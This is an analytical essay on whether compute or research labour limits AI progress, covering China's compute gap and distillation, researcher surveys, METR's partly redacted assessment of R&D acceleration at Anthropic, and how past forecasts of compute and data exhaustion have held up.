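A steady lag does not show that compute is easy to replace. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, the combined improvement is 12-fold a year. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would then match today's frontier after ln(10)/ln(12) years, or about 11 months. One estimate that covers all stages of training puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would shorten the lag to between seven and eight months. A constant tenfold gap in compute would therefore produce a constant lag of less than a year, even if Chinese developers had no special way of saving compute. Epoch AI itself tentatively suggests that the capability gap has been stable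 because the compute gap has not changed much.

Chinese developers have made some efficiency gains. DeepSeek devised a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another) that needs less memory, and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. A shortage of compute may encourage such work, since risky ideas take fewer resources to try on small training runs. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods save more at larger scale, so Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster overall.

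Copying an advance takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. If copying removed most of the need for experiments, developers behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu examined two Chinese developers, and only MiniMax seemed to do so. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, which is close to the other developers' shares.

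Distillation probably helps more. The industry now uses the term loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and said MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these might contain 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion were enough to give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability. In its filing, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers.

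Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Its best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which developers trained on R1's outputs. The savings in pretraining compute were several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and far larger on a mathematics test. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, in which case the ECI would understate how far behind they are.

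Because of distillation, China's experience probably makes a worldwide compute shortage look milder than it would be. A model trained on Claude's answers benefits from the compute that Anthropic used to develop Claude. If chips became scarce for everyone, the leading developers would have no stronger model to learn from.

Some advanced chips also reach China despite the controls, which makes the size of the compute gap uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz concludes that the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, over eight times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in a year. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, at least until the US rule of November 2026 restricted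 this. Spending figures include chips rented in any country, but converting those figures into computation is hard because the same hardware can cost several times more inside China.

In principle, these price differences provide another test of σ. Chips are more expensive in China and junior researchers are cheaper, so if compute and labour are complements, Chinese developers should spend a larger share of their research budgets on compute. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers. On those figures, compute's share was at least 59%, and it could be lower or higher than the 72–75% at MiniMax and Z.ai, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion was pay. The estimate also relied on late-2025 projections, and Anthropic later reported total expenses for the year that were about 30% higher.

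A lack of money may explain much of the gap that observers attribute to export controls. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, it could not have come close to matching OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. Large, profitable Chinese companies such as Alibaba would better show the effect of export controls, because they could afford far more chips than they can legally buy. However, there is little public data on how much compute they give their AI researchers.

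## What researchers and outside evaluators report

Company accounts show only what a developer has bought, but its researchers can often say what it would buy next. If their experiments wait in a queue for chips, another thousand chips would help more than another colleague, while the colleague would help more if chips sit idle because nobody has had time to write the experiments. Economists call the benefit of adding more of an input its marginal value, and no public price or count reveals it inside a company. However, few surveys have asked researchers what they would buy next, and changing the question can reverse the answer.

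### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about automated research. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee at their company replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

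Most of the five interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress. The scenario made that answer likely because it removed any shortage of labour and left few other possible limits. Their remarks about their actual work are more useful. One said that compute already limited experiments, since a backlog was waiting to run, but for small experiments coding time was usually a bigger expense than chips. Another thought that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, was short of talent rather than compute. So even within one company, the team training the largest models might need more chips while another team needs more staff.

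Their estimates of the speed-up varied widely:

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5–10 times for 10 years' worth |

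The size of this disagreement can be roughly expressed with the CES function. With equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour doubles research effort if ρ is −1 and multiplies it by 20 if ρ is about −0.07. Five people in the same industry, answering in the same month, therefore disagreed at least as much as the economic studies of ρ that Davidson cites. The comparison is rough because the researchers were estimating AI progress, which also depends on training compute.

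Much of the disagreement was about how much more work better planning can get out of a fixed number of chips. One researcher thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would make them 5% faster, and another thought it would make them ten times faster. Estimates of the gain from dividing chips and people better between projects ranged from almost nothing to 10–100-fold. Those who expected little gain pointed out that companies already manage their chips closely. One who expected a large gain thought that large companies waste effort on doubtful projects and that executives slow the flow of information.

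They also disagreed about when compute would start to matter most. Researcher 4's speed-up shrinks over longer periods, as one would expect if automated researchers used up the easy improvements and then had to wait for chips. The speed-ups of researchers 1 and 5 grow. One interviewee expected a change as large as the invention of the transformer within 3–10 years, which would give the extra labour new ideas to explore.

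Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Because there were so few interviewees, the range of their answers is more informative than the average.

### Why an earlier survey pointed to talent

*"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023), CSET's report on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, found that more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority if they had more money, and as a limit when choosing projects. Respondents also cited lack of data more often than lack of compute as a reason for rejecting a project. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed responses from more than 500 participants in the same survey and found few differences between universities and industry.

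The survey's date explains part of the contrast with Forethought's interviews. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the survey ran in June and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year, it rose about tenfold between the survey and the interviews.

The respondents' workplaces probably matter more. According to AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), one of CSET's lists of industry researchers consisted mainly of start-up employees, and another covered people with AI job titles at any company in the United States. Few of these people can have worked on the largest models. Respondents who used a lot of compute worried more about access to it and were more likely to make it their first budget priority. The survey's lead author, Micah Musser, argued that policy should fit the AI field as a whole, not a few "important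 but anomalous language models". That is reasonable advice for a government funding universities, but forecasts of frontier progress are about those anomalous models.

The wording of the questions alone could also explain both results. CSET asked researchers about their real projects, with the colleagues they had, while Forethought's interviewers asked about a company with almost unlimited labour. Suppose that 1% more labour now adds 0.7% to a team's research effort and 1% more compute adds 0.3%, with ρ at −0.4. A researcher on that team could reasonably tell CSET that talent matters more. After a 900-fold increase in labour, 1% more labour would add only 0.13% and 1% more compute 0.87%, so the same researcher could tell Forethought that compute is the main limit.

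CSET's question about extra funding comes closest to showing what a team would buy next, because respondents had to consider what each input costs. A question about what matters to a project's success is less useful here, because talent can be essential to every project even when the next million dollars would be best spent on more chips.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have mostly asked how much AI helps people with their work, not which input is scarce. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked how much more value they created with AI, because time savings can overstate AI's benefit. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but might never have spent a week on it without AI.

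People also judge their own productivity badly. In a randomised trial by METR, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

Anthropic's internal surveys have met the same objection. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked which question had produced the fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times.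 According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, had much better evidence than a staff poll. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. The team also examined internal records, which thezvi lists from METR's account: benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic and data efficiency, training compute by type of work, headcount, and spending on inference for AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests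 for data.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. They judged that range from all the evidence, whereas the statistical estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

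Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work.

The acceleration surprised METR. Ideas get harder to find and AI progress has depended on growing compute, so METR had thought a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the company would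 have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

This is the strongest evidence so far that extra research labour can speed up AI progress without faster growth in training compute. The evidence is weaker that it can do so without faster growth in experiment compute, because Anthropic's R&D compute spending also rose steeply in the year to mid-2026 and its researchers may have had many more chips for experiments.

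The doubling also has opposite implications depending on how much labour AI added. Suppose that AI labour caused all of it, that compute grew as before, and that the two inputs have equal weight. A doubling of research effort then implies a ρ of 0 if AI made staff four times as productive, but about −0.8 if it made them 12 times as productive. In the second case, even unlimited labour would speed up research only about 2.4 times, so compute would already be close to a strict bottleneck. The 12-fold figure cannot describe the whole year, because it came from a model that staff had used only recently. It does show why METR needed better data than Slack polls.

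METR also said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports this more broadly, as a finding that no bottlenecks were holding back Anthropic's progress. A chip shortage that slowed Anthropic without stopping it, like the one the company described to investors, would fit METR's statement. METR's list of possible bottlenecks leaves out skilled labour, though a lack of people with good research judgement might show up as slower algorithmic progress.

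### What Anthropic redacted

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. The material it could not describe includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

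Outsiders cannot tell which input came closest to running short at Anthropic, or why METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks. The full report also estimated how much compute, data and algorithmic progress each contributed to the acceleration, but the public version omits these estimates.

Some of the internal data METR saw would also help with the economic models. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would help to estimate the threshold for self-sustaining progress, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents would help to show how much of an R&D budget goes to inference for research. Publishing this data would not have settled every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

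Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and increase the risks that worry METR. That argument is strong for research methods but weaker for a statement of which input was scarcest, although even that could help competitors decide where to spend their money. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors would have liked to know about any looming shortage.

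Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public got the verdict without the evidence, and pointed to an earlier gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

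The two versions would leave readers with different impressions, though they do not strictly contradict each other. The difference mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions and urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full report.

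An outside evaluator also depends on the company's cooperation. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Three questions for managers

Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey of managers that would need far less access. Its three questions cover doubling staff, doubling compute and doubling both. Unlike the surveys above, it is designed to show how well staff and compute can replace each other.

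The simplest way to read the answers is to multiply the speed-up from extra staff by the speed-up from extra compute. If the product is smaller than the speed-up from doubling both, the inputs are complements. If it is larger, they are substitutes. When doubling both would double the pace, the CES function also gives a value for ρ:

s^ρ + c^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

Here s is the speed-up from doubling staff, and c is the speed-up from doubling compute. The weight γ cancels out, so there is no need to assume a value for it.

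Suppose a manager answers 1.3 for staff, 1.4 for compute and 2 for both. The product of the first two answers is 1.82, which is less than 2. The equation gives a ρ of about −0.8, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.55, so unlimited staff would speed up this team's research only about twofold. If the manager had answered 1.4 for staff instead of 1.3, ρ would be about −0.17 and the limit would be about 60-fold.

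No manager can guess that precisely. Averaging many answers would reduce random errors, but not a bias that managers share. Those who compete for chips, for instance, have a reason to exaggerate what more chips would do. Asking managers to imagine ten times the staff would separate the two cases better, since the predicted speed-ups are then 1.8 and 2.8, but their guesses would be even less reliable. A company could compare the answers with how the same managers last spent extra money.

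The survey would also have to specify whether AI agents, and the chips they run on, count as staff. A company could then publish the average answers without describing any of its research methods, which removes much of Anthropic's stated reason for keeping its bottleneck analysis secret.

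## How earlier estimates held up

Researchers have forecast when AI development would run short of key inputs since at least 2018, and several of their forecasts can now be checked. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that training compute could keep growing at its 2018 pace for at most ten more years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, thought a slowdown might already have begun. Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2022 when developers would run out of training text, then revised the date in 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute extends to 2030, so only parts of it can be checked so far.

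| Forecast | What would run out | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Money for a single training run | 2022–2028 | Growth slowed earlier, with money to spare |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Money and chips | Within a few years | Growth slowed, but the limits moved back |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text | Before 2026 | Passed on the original count, but irrelevant after a change of method |
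| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | All usable public text | 2026–2032 | Probably not reached |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, chips, data or time | Not before 2030 | Not yet due |

All five are forecasts of exhaustion. None gives a date at which scarcity would slow AI progress, although readers often took them that way.

### A training run as expensive as the US economy

Carey started from an analysis OpenAI had just published. The compute used in the largest experiment had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. It had doubled every 3.5 months, or grown almost 11-fold a year. The cost of a unit of computation was falling only tenfold every 4–12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising six- to ninefold a year. If AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, the largest experiment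 would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US output, in roughly five years. Carey concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most, depending on how much anyone would spend and how fast chips became cheaper.

The compute trend behind Carey's forecast had already ended. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, by the figures in Lohn and Musser's report. That was only twice what AlphaGo Zero used, whereas the old growth rate would have given about 460 times as much. Lack of money did not cause the slowdown. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on all its final training runs in 2024, when a single run on Carey's trend would have cost more than a trillion dollars. Carey's forecast was correct as an upper bound, but growth can slow long before it reaches such a bound.

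A follow-up post on AI Impacts, which had also published Carey's post, accepted the argument and warned against treating OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. Such systems came within a few years anyway, while compute grew much more slowly than the data had suggested.

Lohn and Musser extended the same trend from GPT-3, assuming that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that its price would stay constant. By 2026, one training run would then cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They did the calculation to show that the trend had to break. Besides the cost, they pointed to the limited supply of chips and to congestion between processors, which becomes harder to manage as a model is spread over more of them. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms.

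Growth in training compute slowed but did not stop. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, released less than three years earlier. A 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model runs has kept growing about fivefold a year. Investors provided more money, chip makers produced more chips, and engineers learned to train one model on 100,000 chips.

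CSET's later paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still found signs that demand for the largest models was slowing. But by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens was growing much faster than the industry's capacity to produce them. Lohn and Musser's expectation about algorithms has held up better than CSET's assessment of demand.

### High-quality text

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news and well-filtered web pages, at 4.6–17 trillion words, and expected developers to have used all of it before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

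The 2022 count put the stock of high-quality text at 6–23 trillion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, just above the middle of that range. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released a year later, on 36 trillion, above the top of the range. Training sets therefore outgrew the estimated stock on schedule, but AI progress did not visibly slow. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

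The forecast failed because its distinction between high-quality and lower-quality text proved unreliable. Penedo and colleagues (2023) showed in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that a model trained only on carefully filtered web pages could do better than one trained on curated collections. Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that developers could train a model on the same text several times with little loss in performance. In their 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues dropped the separate high-quality category and allowed for repetition.

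The researchers raised their central estimate to 300 trillion tokens, about 25 times the middle of the old range. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock 25 times as large postpones exhaustion by ln(25)/ln(2.4), or 3.7 years, which roughly accounts for the move to 2028. The researchers had misjudged which text developers would use much more than how fast they would use it.

The old worry had some basis, because good text may well be scarce. Beam's developers trained on the same text more than once, and published training sets have hardly grown since early 2025. But the 2022 paper did not test whether good text is scarce, which is a weaker claim than that it will run out.

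The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because the period it covers has only just begun. If Epoch AI's inferred figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b is right, a developer may already be near the forecast's central estimate. The dataset sizes that developers publish are about a tenth of that estimate.

### Two years into the 2030 forecast

Epoch AI's growth path for training runs started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 and rose fourfold a year to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. It reached 2 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The path reached about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and it is unclear whether any developer had trained a model that large by then.

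Data-centre construction gives a better check, because satellite images and permits reveal more about buildings than companies disclose about training. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about 1,250-fold in six years. The 2024 forecast also assumed that training runs would last three times as long, which would bring the growth in training compute to about 3,700-fold, compared with the 4,100-fold the forecast required. Construction is therefore almost on schedule, provided that the pace lasts and that a company uses its largest site for a single run.

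So far, the bottlenecks have not appeared in the order Epoch AI expected. It forecast that power would become the limit first and chips second, but in late 2026 buyers were competing hardest for memory, wafers and packaging. It also did not foresee a wafer shortage, but Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. Its forecast that packaging capacity would grow by 30–100% a year has held up better, as industry estimates of TSMC's capacity imply growth of about 90%.

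None of this contradicts the 2030 figure, which is an upper limit. It is less certain that developers will want a training run that large, and in December 2026 one developer gave reasons to doubt that they will.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Outsiders usually infer training compute from a developer's chips, the length of a run, or the performance of the finished model, and they seldom learn whether they were right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

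Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Epoch AI had studied the feasibility of a run 2,000 times larger.

Compute remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the earlier statement because a single run is now a small part of what a developer spends. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At the October 2026 contract rent of about $2.72 per chip-hour, that costs $190 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion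 in the third quarter, so the run would cost about 2% of that.

Forecasters began revising their estimates at once. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov cut his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He also lowered his guess for the company's next large pretraining run to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP at lower numerical precision. The new figure is still close to Epoch AI's path.

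The disclosure covers "most" models, which need not include the largest. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan gave no figure for any single model. Other developers may also differ from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

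An error in estimating compute causes errors in other estimates. Suppose outsiders estimate that a new model was trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP when it used only 10^26. They will then underestimate the improvement in its training methods by a factor of four. If they measure progress over two years, a true sixfold yearly gain in efficiency will look like a threefold one. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress depends on this yearly gain.

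The forecasts of data exhaustion change too, because smaller runs need less text. A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to match the stock of text when such runs reached 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that starts from Grok 4's compute in mid-2025 reaches that level in late 2028, in line with their forecast, while one that starts from 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 reaches it in mid-2031. Overtraining would exhaust the text sooner in both cases.

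Kaplan's figure became public because he and McCandlish decided that publishing it was worth the harm to Anthropic's competitive position. A month earlier, the company had made METR remove most of its best evidence. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate compute. Such reports would reduce the error in bottleneck forecasts more than any improvement in the forecasters' models.

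### How developers and suppliers respond

Forecasts that assume behaviour won't change tend to predict shortages too early, because people start looking for alternatives before an input runs out. Developers responded to the limited supply of curated text by filtering web text better, training on the same text more than once, and using models to rewrite it.

Developers also changed how they train. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes very little growth in pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. Developers instead trained existing models further with reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic's figures show large gains from this further training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch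 Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5, 机器之心 reports. A forecaster who correctly predicted a stall in pretraining would therefore have been wrong to conclude that AI progress would stall too.

Chip supply also responds, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's own AI chips, shipped compute equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It shipped only about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. Broadcom could ship so much more in one quarter because it and its suppliers had committed to the capacity long before.

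There is more reason to trust a forecast of a bottleneck when companies are slow to respond to it. Memory makers cannot move a factory's opening from 2029 to 2027, so new construction is unlikely to upset a forecast of tight memory supply over the next year, though weaker demand could. A developer can rewrite its text filter in weeks, so a forecast about usable text may be out of date by the time it is published.

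The record does not show that developers will always find a way around a shortage, because each of these responses used up a reserve. Filtering let developers who had relied on curated collections use the wider web, and there is no second web to turn to. Repeating a text in training can replace only a limited amount of new text. When RL was new, developers could multiply the compute they used for it many times over without needing more chips in total, because they had used so little before. A forecaster who pushes back every predicted shortage just because earlier ones came late would be assuming that the trend will continue after the conditions that produced it have ended.

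Growth in training compute may also slow because a developer chooses to delay, which looks the same as a chip shortage on a chart. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

### The last points on a curve

Estimates of growth in training compute can depend heavily on the final observation. OpenAI's fit, which ended with AlphaGo Zero, gave growth of almost 11-fold a year. A line from AlexNet to GPT-3, which came out less than three years after AlphaGo Zero, gives under sixfold. Over five years, forecasts from the two rates differ by a factor of about 25.

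Pretraining loss gives a more recent example. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A researcher with access to these figures at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was exhausted. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. At Anthropic it fell from 0.279 for the three Sonnet models to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that better methods caused much of the fall, so the 2025 conclusion may have been right about compute but wrong about how much developers could still gain from pretraining.

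Even with the later figures, people disagree about what happened. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that the loss had been falling 4–10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–2025, but found no matching jump in capability scores.

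Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration also changed within weeks. Adding its latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times, as thezvi notes. Based on the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

Economists have studied this problem for decades because central banks need to know how much spare capacity an economy has now. Economists measure it as the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain without pushing up inflation. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2002) measured how well economists could have estimated the US gap at the time.

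They used an archive of output figures as the government had first published them. For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, they estimated the gap twice, first from only the data available at the time and then from the full, revised series. They repeated this with several standard methods, from simple trend lines to models that also took account of inflation.

The revisions were about as large as the gaps. An economist who had reported output 2% below capacity might later learn that it had been 4% below, or not below at all. Estimates also tended to stay wrong in the same direction for long periods.

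To find the cause of the error, Orphanides and van Norden ran the methods on the revised data but cut the series off at each quarter in turn. Most of the error remained, so corrections to the published figures mattered less than the lack of later data. When output jumps, only later quarters show whether capacity has grown or the economy is overheating. Models that used inflation did no better than the simpler ones.

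### Estimating a threshold

A real-time estimate tries to locate the present. To say whether a threshold has passed, one must also locate the threshold, and economists have found this just as hard. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, examined the unemployment rate below which inflation starts to rise. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to US data:

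change in inflation = a − b × unemployment rate

Inflation is stable when unemployment equals a/b. But many other things move inflation, so the data give only a rough estimate of b, and dividing by it makes the estimate of a/b very uncertain. A typical 95% confidence interval for this threshold in 1990 ran from 5.1% to 7.7%. Unemployment averaged 5.6% that year, so the estimates could not show whether it was above or below the threshold.

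The three economists tried models in which the threshold stayed constant, drifted slowly, moved at random or depended on labour market conditions. They used monthly and quarterly data and several measures of expected inflation. The interval stayed wide, which suggests that the data held too little information, not that one model was badly chosen.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining AI progress has the same weakness. Their threshold ranges from about 7% to 23% per index point, depending on the growth rates assumed, and this overlaps the 2–9% range for the observed effect.

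The comparison with economics is imperfect in several ways, some of which favour AI forecasters. An output gap fluctuates around zero, so an error as large as the gap can make a boom look like a slump. The inputs to AI grow exponentially, so errors in estimating their size have a fairly small effect on estimated exhaustion dates. If compute grows fourfold a year, a fourfold mistake about today's level moves the date by only one year. The same is not true of the slowdown threshold, which depends on how progress responds to each input.

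Forecasters can also see some of AI's future supply under construction. TSMC and SK Hynix have announced when their next factories should open, whereas nobody can look up an economy's capacity for 2028.

In other ways, AI bottlenecks are harder to estimate. Orphanides and van Norden found that errors in the published data were the smaller problem, but for AI they may be the larger one, since the most important figures are never published. Economists also had half a century of quarterly US data, over which firms hired and set prices in broadly similar ways, whereas frontier AI developers went from relying on pretraining to relying heavily on reinforcement learning in about two years, and then improved pretraining again.

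The economists could measure revisions because somebody had kept the old figures. AI forecasters often update their databases and methods in place. Epoch AI, for instance, moved its capabilities index to a new statistical model in November 2026, so scores downloaded today may differ from those used in earlier studies. An archive of AI estimates as first published would let researchers repeat the 2002 test on compute, data and capabilities, and quantify how far to trust the latest estimates.

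## Use in planning for safety

Safety planners want to know when AI systems will reach abilities that need new safeguards, and a bottleneck could delay that date by years. To account for this, a forecaster extends the past trend in some measure of ability, estimates how much of the trend came from growing compute, and slows the trend from the year when compute growth is likely to fall. The adjustment depends on when compute growth slows rather than when chips become expensive.

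Whitfill and colleagues set out this calculation in full in 2025. They forecast the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agents complete in half of their attempts. METR had found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### From compute growth to a date

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

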